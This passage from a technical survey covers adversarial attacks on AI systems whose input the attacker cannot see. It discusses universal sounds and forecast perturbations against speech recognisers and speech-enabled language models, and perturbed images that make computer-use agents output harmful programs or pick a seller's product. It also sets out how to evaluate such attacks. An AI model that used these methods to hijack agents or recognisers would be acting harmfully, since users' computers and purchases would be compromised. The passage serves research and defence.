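Suppose that two sounds can follow, each equally likely, and that their gradients have length 1 and are perpendicular. A perturbation halfway between the two gradients achieves 71% of the gain possible if the attacker knew the next sound, whichever sound comes. If one sound is 90% likely given the speech so far, the mean gradient is (0.9, 0.1), and an attacker who follows it achieves 91% on average. With 16 equally likely sounds and perpendicular gradients, the attacker achieves 25%.

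As d + T grows, past speech becomes less useful for predicting the speech that the perturbation will overlap, and the best forecast-based perturbation approaches the universal sound. Uncertain timing has the same effect, because the attacker must average over offsets as well as words. Forecasting is therefore most useful when the delay is short and known.

Forecasting also requires a microphone near the speaker and a computer fast enough to keep up with the speech. A universal sound needs only a loudspeaker, and Li and colleagues suggest hiding it in the soundtrack of an online video. But because the sound is fixed, a defender can learn it and subtract it, as radio receivers can with a fixed signal. Chiquier and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer forecasting.

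### Echo

Even an attacker who knew every coming word would not know the recogniser's exact input, because the room changes both sounds before they reach the microphone. The microphone receives

r = h_s ∗ x + h_a ∗ δ + n

where x is the speech and n is background noise. The room impulse responses h_s and h_a list the direct sound and its echoes, each with its own delay and strength, for the path from the speaker and the path from the attacker's loudspeaker. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which adds up all these delayed copies.

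An echo whose path is 3.4 metres longer than the direct one arrives 10 milliseconds later. At 1 kHz, lengthening a path by 9 cm changes the phase by about 90 degrees, so a small movement of the speaker or microphone can change how the sounds combine. Echoes also make the perturbation last longer, which may help the attacker, and they make earlier words overlap later ones.

Li and colleagues prepared for unknown rooms by passing the sound through a randomly chosen impulse response at each training step. They used 218 measured responses, added recorded background noise, and removed frequencies that ordinary loudspeakers and microphones handle badly. With the loudspeaker about 2.6 metres from the microphone, the attack succeeded in 89.9% of indoor trials against command recognition and 89.3% against speaker recognition. In a moving car, the rates were 78% and 74%.

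This robustness made the sounds less like birdsong. The power of the birdsong recording relative to the attacker's changes fell from 13.7 to 6.0 dB for commands and from 8.3 to 4.7 dB for speakers. In a separate test with a live speaker, success fell from 100% at one metre to 62% at five metres. The sound was also quieter at five metres, so echo was not the only cause.

Chiquier and colleagues left room echo out of their training because strong echo already defeats recognisers. They played the perturbation in real rooms but report only a few examples and no error rates. A room test needs a control because echo alone may cause errors, and *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) includes one. After playback and re-recording, the word error rate was 7.45% for unmodified speech and 78.23% for perturbed speech. The attacker had every utterance in advance, so this test measures the effect of the room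 but not of unknown words. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) goes further in preparing for unknown rooms by summing the loss over more than 700 simulated rooms at every training step.

### Tests on current recognisers

Forecasting still works, but the best recent result is much weaker than the one on DeepSpeech. *Hearing the Unspoken* gives a partial transcript to a large language model, which predicts the next words. A second model combines this prediction with the recorded speech to generate the perturbation. The perturbation had a hundredth of the speech's power and raised the word error rate from 2% to over 35%. Predicting the words contributed up to 20 percentage points of that increase.

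The increase was about three times that of Chiquier and colleagues' method, which implies that the older method added roughly 11 points, compared with 69 on DeepSpeech. Differences in loudness and set-up may explain some of the decline. The new system also has a harder forecasting task. It takes 0.6 seconds to generate a three-second sound, so the end of that sound has to suit words spoken at least 3.6 seconds after the last clean speech.

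Playing the sound before the speech avoids the need to match any particular word. Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, tested this on 13 openly available recognisers, including versions of OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's Omnilingual ASR. They computed a sound p of about one second by minimising the average of

L( f(p ⊕ x), y(x) )

over many speech recordings x, where ⊕ joins two recordings end to end and y(x) is the transcript the attacker wants. In digital tests, the sound inserted the phrase "Give me a wrong answer" before the real transcript in 97.6% of cases. On eight of the recognisers, Liu and colleagues also tried to replace the entire transcript with a fixed sentence, and succeeded in 93.4% of cases.

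The sound can change words it never overlaps because these eight recognisers produce the transcript one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the earlier pieces as well as on the audio. A sound at the start can control the first pieces. If it also makes the recogniser output its end marker, transcription stops and the real speech never appears in the transcript.

Over the air, the two attacks succeeded in 91.5% and 89.5% of cases, but indoors the loudspeaker stood only 10 to 20 cm from the victim's laptop. The indoor tests also used only two speech recordings, so they provide little evidence that the sound works on arbitrary speech. A test with five people in free conversation is more convincing, although Liu and colleagues give its results only as a chart. They played the sound when someone began to speak or during a pause, so the attacker still needed rough timing, despite the title's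 claim that the attack is free of synchronisation.

Liu and colleagues' attacker also knows the recogniser's parameters. In one demonstration, the sound inserted its phrase into the transcript of a voice assistant based on Whisper, while Zoom's transcription of the same scene contained only the user's question. They take this as evidence that the sound is inconspicuous. The result also suggests that the attack did not transfer to Zoom's recogniser, which it was not designed to fool.

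*Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) reports better transfer for a universal perturbation meant to protect live speech from surveillance, including surveillance by commercial recognisers. The perturbation succeeded in 87.5% of cases in a real-time test and in 69% over the air.

*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) extends fixed-sound attacks to language models that accept speech. The sounds silenced the model or made it perform a different task in over 95% of cases. Some worked only when the speaker was of a certain gender or spoke a certain language. The attacker doesn't need to know who will speak, because the victim's model distinguishes the speakers.

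## Images shown to software agents with unknown screens and requests

An attacker who posts an image online has plenty of time to prepare it, unlike one who disturbs live speech, but does not know what will surround the image when the victim's model processes it. This problem arises in attacks on software agents that operate a computer for a user. Such an agent repeatedly takes a screenshot and passes it, along with the user's request, to a vision-language model, which produces text from images and text. The agent then carries out the clicks, keystrokes or code in the model's output. If the attacker's image is on the screen, it becomes part of the model's input.

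In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) perturbed images so that the model would output a harmful program instead of the next step of the user's task. They measured separately how well the attack worked on new requests, new screens and new models.

### What the model receives

The experiments used a test environment for agents on Windows and the openly available Llama 3.2 Vision models. At each step, the model receives:

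- The user's request.
- A fixed system prompt that explains how to operate the computer.
- A record of the agent's earlier steps.
- A list of the text, buttons and icons on the screen, made by a separate program called a screen parser.
- The screenshot, scaled to the model's input size, with the parser's numbered boxes drawn on it.

The attacker controls only the pixels of one image. Depending on the setting, this is either the middle of the desktop wallpaper (about a seventh of the screenshot) or the picture in a social media post (about a ninth). The attacker can change each colour value by at most 25 on a scale from 0 to 255, and by less towards the corners of the wallpaper patch.

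Everything else can vary without the attacker's knowledge except the system prompt, which Aichberger and colleagues kept fixed. The text alone came to about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on the desktop and 5,200 on the social media page, where the parser found 62 elements, compared with 18 on the desktop.

The attack is targeted, and it is unusually demanding because the model must exactly reproduce a particular program of 33 or 52 tokens. One program fills the computer's memory and the other opens a website.

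Success also depends on how the model chooses its tokens. When its temperature setting is 0, it always takes the most probable token. At temperature 1, it draws each token at random according to the computed probabilities, so the chance of producing the complete program falls with each token. If each of 52 tokens has a probability of 99%, the complete program appears in only 59% of outputs.

### From random views to random screens

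The method of preparing for unknown surroundings comes from work on physical objects. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted an object to fool an image classifier from any angle. The attacker knows the object but not the view, so they averaged over random views. In the notation of the earlier sections, they minimised the average over random transformations t of

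L( f(t(x + δ)), y )

where x is the object's surface pattern, δ is the change to it, and y is the label the attacker wants. The transformation t can rotate, move or light the object, or imitate the noise of a camera. A second term keeps the visible change small.

Their results show how far this can go:

| Test | Trials | Output was the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Flat images, simulated changes | 1,000 images, 1,000 transformations each | 96.4% |
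| Simulated 3D objects | 200 combinations of object and label, 100 poses each | 83.4% |
| 3D-printed turtle, to be labelled "rifle" | 100 photographs | 82% |
| 3D-printed baseball, to be labelled "espresso" | 100 photographs | 59% |

Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and they offer no guarantee outside the chosen range. In preliminary tests, they found that universal perturbations are not automatically robust to transformations, so an attacker who has prepared for unknown images is not necessarily prepared for unknown views.

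Aichberger and colleagues average over requests and screens instead of views. Their attacker minimises the average over sampled requests p and screens s of

L( f(p, s ⊕ δ), y )

where s ⊕ δ is the screen with the perturbation added inside the attacker's image, and y is the harmful program. This is the universal objective with two things varying at once, much as speech attackers average over recordings and time offsets. With 12 requests and 12 screens, the attacker has 144 combinations to average over.

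### New requests and new screens

Aichberger and colleagues first computed four patches, one for each combination of setting and program, each for a single request and screen. Each patch always worked on the request and screen it was made for. With new requests on the same screen, the patches worked in 57% to 100% of cases at temperature 0 and in 31% to 66% at temperature 1. They never worked on new screens.

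Aichberger and colleagues planned to test 12 new requests, but their reported success rates of 91%, 78% and 57% fit 21, 18 and 13 successes out of 23. They therefore probably tested every request except the one they used to compute the patch.

The attack failed completely when the attacker did not know the screen, but its success fell much less when the attacker did not know the request. One reason may be that a request is only a sentence or two among thousands of tokens, while a new screen changes both the picture around the patch and the parser's list of elements. An experimenter could test which of these two changes matters more by giving the model a new picture with the old list, and then the old picture with a new list.

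Averaging almost eliminated the difference. The next table gives the lowest and highest success rates among four patches, each computed over all 144 pairs of request and screen. For every row, Aichberger and colleagues tested each patch with one output per pair at temperature 0 and five at temperature 1.

| What was new to the attacker | Success at temperature 0 | Success at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
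| Nothing | 100% | 90–93% |
| Requests | 100% | 87–94% |
| Screens | 99–100% | 77–91% |
| Requests and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| Screen parser | 69–100% | 32–73% |
| Requests, screens and parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |

New requests made almost no difference to the attack's success rate. At temperature 1, new screens lowered it by 2 to 4 percentage points on the desktop and by 8 to 13 on the social media page. Posts on a social media page vary more than icons on a desktop, and the length of the model's text input also varied more with the social media page.

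The attacker did not know the exact screen, but 12 sample screens were enough because the new screens closely resembled them. On the desktop, the wallpaper stayed the same and only the icons moved, never covering the patch. On the social media page, the attacker's post always came first and only the posts below it changed.

Replacing the parser reduced the attack's success more than changing requests and screens together. A different parser detects different elements and describes them differently, so the model's input changes even if the screen is identical. Aichberger and colleagues expect that averaging over several parsers would help, but did not try it.

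### Earlier steps and other models

An agent may have taken several steps before it encounters the image, and its input also includes a record of those steps. Aichberger and colleagues tested this situation by asking the agent to summarise the latest posts on a social media site, starting from an empty desktop. The agent reached the site in one to ten steps, and they then inserted the patches into prepared screenshots of it.

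With the earlier steps included, one patch succeeded in 67% of cases on new screens at temperature 0 and the other in 42%, whereas both succeeded in all cases without those steps. The results at temperature 1 are less reliable because the agent failed to reach the site in four of five runs.

The attack's success rate fell most when the model changed. Aichberger and colleagues computed one desktop patch for three Llama models together. It succeeded on all three in at least 91% of cases at temperature 1, even with new requests and screens. On a fourth model, it never succeeded with any of the 576 pairs of requests and screens, at any temperature. With 16 outputs per pair, that is 9,216 outputs.

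The fourth model was the 90-billion-parameter Llama before instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions), and the attacker had used the tuned version of the same size. Scientific American's *The New Frontier of AI Hacking* quotes Aichberger as saying that the attacker needs access to the model inside the agent. Once this attacker averaged over requests and screens, not knowing the model weakened the attack much more than not knowing the input.

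### An image that can appear anywhere

Aichberger and colleagues never moved their patches, so they did not test unknown positions. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentHijack* with a patch on a web page. The patch worked in 11 of 12 trials at the position they had computed it for, and in none of 96 trials across eight other positions. An attacker who does not prepare for unknown positions can therefore fail every time, as can one who does not prepare for unknown screens.

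*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) presents an attack for this case. A user asks an agent to buy something from an online shop that displays five products in a grid, and the attacker is a seller who wants the agent to pick a particular one. The seller controls that product's photo and knows the grid's layout, but does not know where the photo will appear or which products will compete with it.

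The right place to click depends on the photo's position, so an attacker cannot aim for a single output. Seip and Hein instead targeted the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the output. They increased the photo's average share of the attention across all five positions and many sets of competing products.

The agent chose the seller's product in 83.7% of cases on average when the photo was modified, compared with about 20% when it was not. With the model Qwen3-VL and an agent that outputs only an action, the attention attack succeeded in 80.8% of cases, compared with 32.5% for an attack that optimised the model's output instead.

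Seip and Hein's perturbations also worked on fine-tuned versions of the models they had used, whereas Aichberger and colleagues' patch failed completely on a closely related model. The tasks may explain much of this difference, since Seip and Hein's attack needs the agent to pick one product out of five, while Aichberger and colleagues' needs it to produce dozens of tokens in the right order.

The unknowns here differ from those in Athalye and colleagues' work. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) argues that web agents' inputs vary mainly in which items appear on the page and where, rather than in the angle or shape of the image. Its attack therefore averages over rearranged pages.

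An attacker who controls the page's code has an easier task than one who can only upload a photo. In *WebInject* (2025), code in the page adds the perturbation to the pixels after the browser has drawn them, so the attacker can perturb a large area of the page at a known position. The screenshot still depends on the user's monitor, so the attack computes one perturbation for several monitors.

### From the output to the computer

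Aichberger and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model outputs the harmful program exactly. They expect the agent to run the program because it is in the format the agent executes.

Liu, Sun and colleagues checked whether the attack changed anything on the computer. They ran every combination of 15 harmful goals, two web pages and four harmless user tasks on five models, for 600 cases in total. The target text appeared in 84.5% of cases, the agent accepted it as an action in 47.0%, and the intended change to the computer occurred in only 20.3%.

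These attackers had more favourable conditions than most, because they had computed each patch on the victim's own model, for the same page layouts and a fixed position. But the agent had to open a terminal before entering the command, so a correct command could still fail if it came at the wrong moment. Aichberger and colleagues' programs include the step of opening the right application, which should reduce such failures, but their success rates measure outputs rather than damage.

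### Compression and confirmation

A website may shrink, crop or recompress an uploaded image. Aichberger and colleagues knew how the agent scales screenshots and accounted for it, but they did not test any processing by a website. Their paper contains no compression test, although Scientific American reports that the hidden command survived resizing and compression. The researchers list recompression, random cropping and blurring as possible defences and warn that these could also make the agent worse at its job.

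When Seip and Hein saved the modified photo as a JPEG at quality 75, the agent chose the product in only 22.6% of cases, close to the rate for an unmodified photo. When they included compression in the optimisation, the rate rose to 41.3%.

This partly supports Athalye and colleagues' argument that random transformations are not a secure defence, because an attacker can average over them too. But the recovery was incomplete, so a defender may still gain something from each additional transformation if the attacker can't make the perturbation stronger.

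Aichberger and colleagues also did not test agents that ask for confirmation. Their agent's system prompt states that the user has given "full and complete permission" to execute any code needed for the task. A user who wanted a summary of some posts would probably refuse to approve a program that fills the computer's memory. Aichberger and colleagues suggest, but did not test, automating such a check with a module that compares the user's request with the next action and never processes the image.

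User confirmation would be less effective against Seip and Hein's attack, because the user did ask the agent to buy something and would have to notice that it had chosen the wrong product.

In Scientific American, Adel Bibi, another of the researchers, suggests retraining models on strong patches to make them more robust. His colleague Alasdair Paren warns that companies with closed models could be vulnerable too, and that secrecy makes the weaknesses harder to find. The article quotes no company that develops agents and reports that there were no known attacks of this kind outside experiments.

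Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a very low success rate would be dangerous. If hundreds of millions of people used agents, an attack that succeeded once in a million times would still compromise hundreds of computers. This is a good reason to take an attack seriously even if it often fails. But the success rate varies between models, and a patch that almost always works on one may never work on another. The number of victims would therefore depend mainly on how many people use an agent built on a model the attacker has, and how many of those agents come across the image.

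## How to test an attack with the input withheld

Researchers who withhold the victim's input measure power at different places, count success differently and often withhold something else at the same time, so their figures are hard to compare. An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by taking the following steps in order:

1. State separately what the attacker knows about the input, the channel, the timing, the model and the preprocessing.
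2. Fix the perturbation's power at the victim's receiver.
3. Draw the attacker's sample inputs independently of the test inputs.
4. Run the attack alongside four comparisons: no attack, noise, the strongest input-specific attack, and the same attack computed on the wrong input.
5. Withhold one kind of knowledge at a time.
6. Report success by class, success relative to full knowledge and the extra power needed, each with its uncertainty.

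### What the attacker knows

A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) says that a claim about an attack is meaningful only under an explicit threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain why claims about defences need one: without it, either no experiment can contradict the claim or any experiment can.

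Labels such as "white-box" are too coarse for this purpose. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) already complained that researchers used the same word for different threat models. A table with one row for each kind of knowledge is clearer:

| Knowledge of | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The exact samples | The class, or the same transmission received elsewhere | Only other signals of the same kind |
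| Channel | The exact gains | Their distribution | Nothing |
| Timing | The start of the victim's window | The start, within a stated error | Any start equally likely |
| Model | Its parameters | Its architecture, or answers to queries | Nothing, so the attacker trains a surrogate |
| Preprocessing | Every filter and scaling step | The type of input, such as a spectrogram | Nothing |

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, proposed a similar list with four entries: features, algorithms, instances (the training examples the attacker has) and leverage (the features the attacker can change). The exact input appears only in a question about whether the attacker can access exact feature values, and the list has no entry for channel or timing. For each entry, they ask whether the study states a limit on the attacker and whether the researchers tested the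 attack under that limit. Both questions also work for the longer list.

If the input is unknown because it does not exist yet, the threat model should also limit the attacker's computing time. Carlini and colleagues see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* does not credit a defence for slowing an attack from one second to ten. Live speech is an exception, because after a delay of nine seconds the speaker is already saying something else.

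### Power at the receiver

The perturbation should reach the victim with the same average power in every run. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals* (Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, 2024) compares the energy of the signal when the victim receives it with the energy of the perturbation when the attacker generates it. If the attacker's channel weakens the perturbation by 20 dB, a perturbation 10 dB below the signal by this measure is 30 dB below it at the receiver.

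If the attacker knows the channel, the experimenter should also report the transmitted power, because comparing attacks at equal received power leaves out part of the benefit of that knowledge.

Some algorithms determine the perturbation's power themselves. DeepFool, for example, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the output. When Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler computed DeepFool perturbations on two different surrogates, the victim's accuracy was nearly the same, at 46.6% and 47.2%, but the perturbations from the surrogate that resembled the victim less had three times the power. An experimenter can scale both sets of perturbations to the same power before comparing them.

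### Separate samples

If the attacker's samples and the test inputs come from the same recording, the attacker may have part of the supposedly unknown input. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler cut their simulated Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals into windows of 512 samples starting one sample apart, so neighbouring windows share 511 samples. The researchers don't describe how they split the windows between training and testing, but a random split would put near-copies of most test inputs in the training set.

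According to their description, successive windows in RML2016.10a, the dataset used in most of the modulation experiments, also overlap by half. If an experimenter splits the windows at random into equal training and test sets, about three quarters of the test windows share samples with at least one training window. This overlap hardly helps an attacker who uses 40 or 50 signals out of 110,000, but it may help one who trains a surrogate on the whole training set.

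The experimenter should divide the recordings into sets before cutting them into windows, preferably by day, place or device, so that windows from the same recording don't end up in different sets. Besides the signals used to build the perturbation and those used to test it, the attacker needs a third set for choices such as the perturbation's sign. If an experimenter tries ten perturbations on the test inputs and reports the best, the result overstates the attack's success, even if no recording appears in more than one set.

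### The four comparisons

| Comparison | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| No attack | The model makes these errors anyway |
| Noise of equal received power | Any interference of this strength would do the same |
| Same attack, computed on the wrong input | The attack works because of what it knows about this input |
| Strongest input-specific attack | The attack fails because the model is robust, not because the input is unknown |

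The run without an attack should include everything in the attack run except the perturbation. In one test by Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, the simulated channel from attacker to victim added noise as strong as the signal. This noise alone lowered accuracy on the Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals to around 70%, compared with more than 90% in their ordinary tests, so only a further drop should count as the effect of the attack.

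For the noise comparison, Carlini and colleagues recommend at least 10,000 random tries per input, because they want to know whether any successful perturbation exists. An attacker who can't see the input or the result gets only one try, so this test should use one random draw per input. Testing a second noise signal with the same spectrum as the perturbation would show whether the attack needs a particular waveform or only power at the right frequencies.

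The test should use two wrong inputs, one from the same class as the true input and one from another class. If a perturbation made for another signal of the same class works as well as one made for the true input, the attacker needs to know only the class. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler in effect ran this comparison by adding each perturbation to a later window. On the modulation data, a shift of one window weakened the attack and further shifts made no difference, because the dataset is shuffled and the next window is an unrelated signal. On the Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G data, the attack weakened until the shift reached about 50 windows, or only 50 samples. Even then it lowered accuracy more than noise did, so part of its effect did not depend on the exact input.

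If the input-specific attack used as a baseline is weak, withholding the input seems to matter little, as in Kim and colleagues' comparison with targeted inversion. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on a single gradient step and suggest doubling the number of steps to check that success no longer rises. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler measured 12.8% accuracy under a single-step attack and 8.1% under DeepFool at almost equal power.

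Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, found that researchers claim that each new attack is better than earlier ones, but test the attacks with different settings and numbers of calls to the model. Their benchmark compares attacks under the same conditions, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a public leaderboard that ranks individual implementations. The experimenter should let the fully informed attacker send the universal perturbation whenever it works better.

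### One kind of knowledge at a time

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler varied the attacker's knowledge of the model in steps. The attacker had the exact input and used a single gradient step, with the perturbation 12.1 dB below the signal in every row:

| What the attacker knew about the victim's network | Victim's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 12.8% |
| Everything except the trained weights | 19.7% |
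| The types and order of the layers, but not their sizes | 34.8% |
| Only the kind of network | 35.6% |
| Nothing | 48.4% |

Because only one kind of knowledge changes, the differences can be attributed to it. A further attack is harder to interpret because it withholds both the victim's training data and the victim's input. It uses a surrogate trained on the attacker's own recordings and takes the gradient at the signal the attacker receives.

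The loss from withholding two kinds of knowledge is not always the sum of the separate losses. With a random phase, for example, the first-order gain averages zero even if the attacker has the exact input, so an experimenter who withholds the phase first could conclude that knowing the input doesn't help the attacker. A better design removes each of the five kinds of knowledge, one at a time, from a fully informed attacker, then gives each one by itself to an attacker who has none. This takes 12 runs, including the two baselines, whereas testing every combination takes 32.

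### Useful measures

An overall success rate needs a definition because some researchers count every wrong output, while others count only wrong outputs on inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. The success rate for each class shows whether the attack fails on some classes, and how often the model gives its most common output shows whether it still distinguishes between inputs.

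Success relative to full knowledge is

R = (s − s_noise) / (s_full − s_noise)

where s is the success rate with the input withheld, s_full that of the strongest input-specific attack, and s_noise that of noise, all at the same received power. R is 0 if the attack does no better than noise and 1 if the missing input costs nothing.

The extra power is how many more decibels of power the withheld-input attack needs than the fully informed attack to reach a chosen success rate. It uses the same idea as the robustness measure of Mummadi and colleagues, the smallest perturbation that causes a set error rate. The experimenter finds the extra power from a curve of success rate against power for each attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend such curves and expect every attack to reach 100% success at unlimited power. That check does not suit a single fixed perturbation, whose success rate may level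 off at 1 − 1/K for K equally common classes, so the chosen success rate has to be below that level.

They also recommend counting an input as vulnerable if any of the tested attacks succeeds on it, which can overstate the success of an attacker who cannot see the input. Suppose one perturbation fools the model on half of the inputs and a second fools it on the other half. By this count, the attacks succeed on every input. But the attacker doesn't know which perturbation to send, and succeeds only half the time. The experimenter should instead compute each perturbation's success rate over all the inputs, then choose the perturbation with the highest rate.

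Flowers and colleagues use a measure that also shows how close a failed attack came. They subtract the highest score of any wrong class from the score of the right class. A negative result means the attack succeeded, but if the result is only just below zero, a little noise could undo that success.

If the transmitter perturbs its own signal, the experimenter also has to report the bit error rate at the intended receiver. Flowers and colleagues compared perturbed and unperturbed signals at equal bit error rates. With QPSK, the transmitter needed 4 dB more power to lower the eavesdropper's accuracy below 20% without raising its bit error rate. With QAM16, perturbations at a PSR of −4 dB and 0 dB caused bit error rates of about 16% and 25% even without noise. At equal bit error rates, the eavesdropper recognised these signals more often than unperturbed ones, so the transmitter would have hidden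 its modulation better by sending a weaker, unperturbed signal.

### An invented example with ten classes

In a hypothetical example, an experimenter tests two attacks on a ten-class classifier, using 100 inputs from each class. Attack A makes the classifier output class 7 for every input. Attack B causes errors equally often in all classes and spreads the wrong outputs evenly.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
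|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 90% | 90% |
| Success on class 7 | 0% | 90% |
| Success on each other class | 100% | 90% |
| Share of the most common output | 100% | 10% |
| Overall success if 60% of inputs belong to class 7 | 40% | 90% |

Attack A never succeeds on class 7, which the overall rate does not show. If class 7 is a device the attacker wants to shut out, the attack is useless. It is also easy to notice because the classifier gives the same answer every time.

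Now suppose that attack A used one fixed perturbation at a PSR of −16 dB. At this power, noise causes errors on 15% of inputs and the strongest input-specific attack causes errors on 99%, so R = (90 − 15)/(99 − 15), or 89%. Even with R this high, the missing input can matter a lot. If the input-specific attack already reaches 90% at −26 dB, the attacker without the input needs ten times the power for the same success. R doesn't reflect this difference because both attacks are close to the highest rates they can reach.

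### How many trials

With n independent trials and an observed success rate p, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96. For 900 successes in 1,000 trials, the interval runs from 88.0% to 91.7%. For 90 successes in 100 trials, it runs from 82.6% to 94.5%. The method also works for rates of 0% and 100%. Attack A's 0 successes in 100 trials on class 7 are compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%.

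Ruling out rare successes takes many trials. If an attack never succeeds in n trials, the upper limit on its success rate is roughly 3/n, so an experimenter needs about three million trials without a success to show that the rate is below one in a million.

These formulas assume independent trials. If 5,000 windows start one sample apart in a single recording, they cover only 5,511 samples, enough for ten non-overlapping windows. An interval calculated for 5,000 trials would be far too narrow.

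Testing one perturbation on a thousand inputs measures only how well that perturbation works. To evaluate the method that produced it, the experimenter has to draw new attacker samples and compute the perturbation again. If ten such repetitions have a mean success rate of 90% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the 95% interval for the method's mean success rate is about 87% to 93%, however many inputs each repetition used.

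### Synchronisation, transmission and adaptation

An experiment that assumes perfect synchronisation gives the attacker knowledge that the threat model may rule out. In tests by Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, a shift of one sample considerably weakened a single-step attack. On the modulation data, their weaker perturbations did no better than noise when shifted by more than ten samples. They also write that universal perturbations lose their tolerance to shifts smaller than a window. They did not test this, and Sadeghi and Larsson's experiment with circular shifts is evidence against it.

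Flowers and colleagues found that a frequency error of 0.1% of the sample rate, the smallest they tried, raised the eavesdropper's accuracy on perturbed signals by about 10%. In a fair test, each trial uses new timing, phase and frequency errors drawn from a stated range.

A digital test is not an over-the-air attack, even if it includes all these errors. The experimenter should state whether the perturbation was added to the stored data, a simulated channel, a cable or the air. Adding it to a finished spectrogram is even less like a transmission. In an over-the-air test, alternating between the attack, noise and silence within one session keeps a change in the channel from favouring one of them.

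Both sides should also have a chance to adapt. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing a defence only against an attacker who is unaware of it, and Mummadi and colleagues criticise two earlier defences against universal perturbations for being tested this way. An attacker can know the defence without knowing the input. For example, the attacker may know that a receiver subtracts repeated signals but not know the next message. The defender should in turn know the attack method and have time to measure the perturbation. Otherwise the experiment measures only how well the attack works the first time.

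### Worst-case or realistic attackers

Researchers disagree about whether to withhold knowledge from the attacker. Carlini and colleagues argue for assuming full knowledge of the system, because a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, and because secrets leak. Worst-case tests can also reveal rare failures that random tests would probably miss. A million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a billion cases.

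They do allow the defender to keep some information secret, on two conditions. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. They had cryptographic keys and random numbers in mind, but the conditions are a useful test for inputs too. Encrypted message bits roughly meet both, since they change with every message and knowing the old ones doesn't help to predict the next. A LoRa preamble meets neither because it is public and fixed. Live speech only partly meets them, since a listener can partly predict the next words.

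The argument for testing weaker attackers is that worst-case results are a poor guide to actual danger. Suciu and colleagues warn that overestimating an attacker gives an inaccurate picture of the threat. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue from real-world evidence that attackers use simple tactics, and call for threat models that account for the attacker's costs. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, found that all the threat models it examined occur in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has more access than is common in practice.

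*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this argument to network intrusion detection systems. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues as saying there is no concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients to evade detection. This is weak support, because a successful evasion may leave no trace. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) gives a counterargument, that attackers could search without gradients by trying random changes and keeping the best, but it assumes rather than shows that such an attacker would follow a similar strategy.

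This part of the dispute is mostly about knowledge of the model. A network intruder writes their own traffic and so knows much of the input, while a radio attacker may have the victim's model but not see the input. What counts as realistic therefore depends on the system, which is another reason to list each kind of knowledge separately.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, show how a company could use an estimate of practical risk. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model and p the share of inputs that are attacks. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and all errors cost the same, a robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less accuracy than

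z = pA

before counting the cost of training it. With A = 95% and p = 1%, the limit is 0.95 percentage points. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models.

A test with the input withheld can replace the assumption that every attack succeeds. If attacks succeed at a rate s and each adversarial error costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the same calculation gives

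z = kp(s + A − 1) / (1 − p + kp)

| Success rate s | Equal costs (k = 1) | Attack costs 100 times as much (k = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 points | 48 points |
| 50% | 0.45 points | 23 points |

Halving the success rate roughly halves the accuracy worth giving up, but the cost of a successful attack matters far more. Raff and colleagues accept that a successful attack can cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary error, as when a fraudster moves a loan out of legal reach. For such a system, designers should plan for an attacker who has the input unless the input passes the two tests for a secret. If it does, the success rate with the input withheld is the better estimate of s, as long as the company keeps checking p. Attackers are likely to use an attack more often once they learn that it works.
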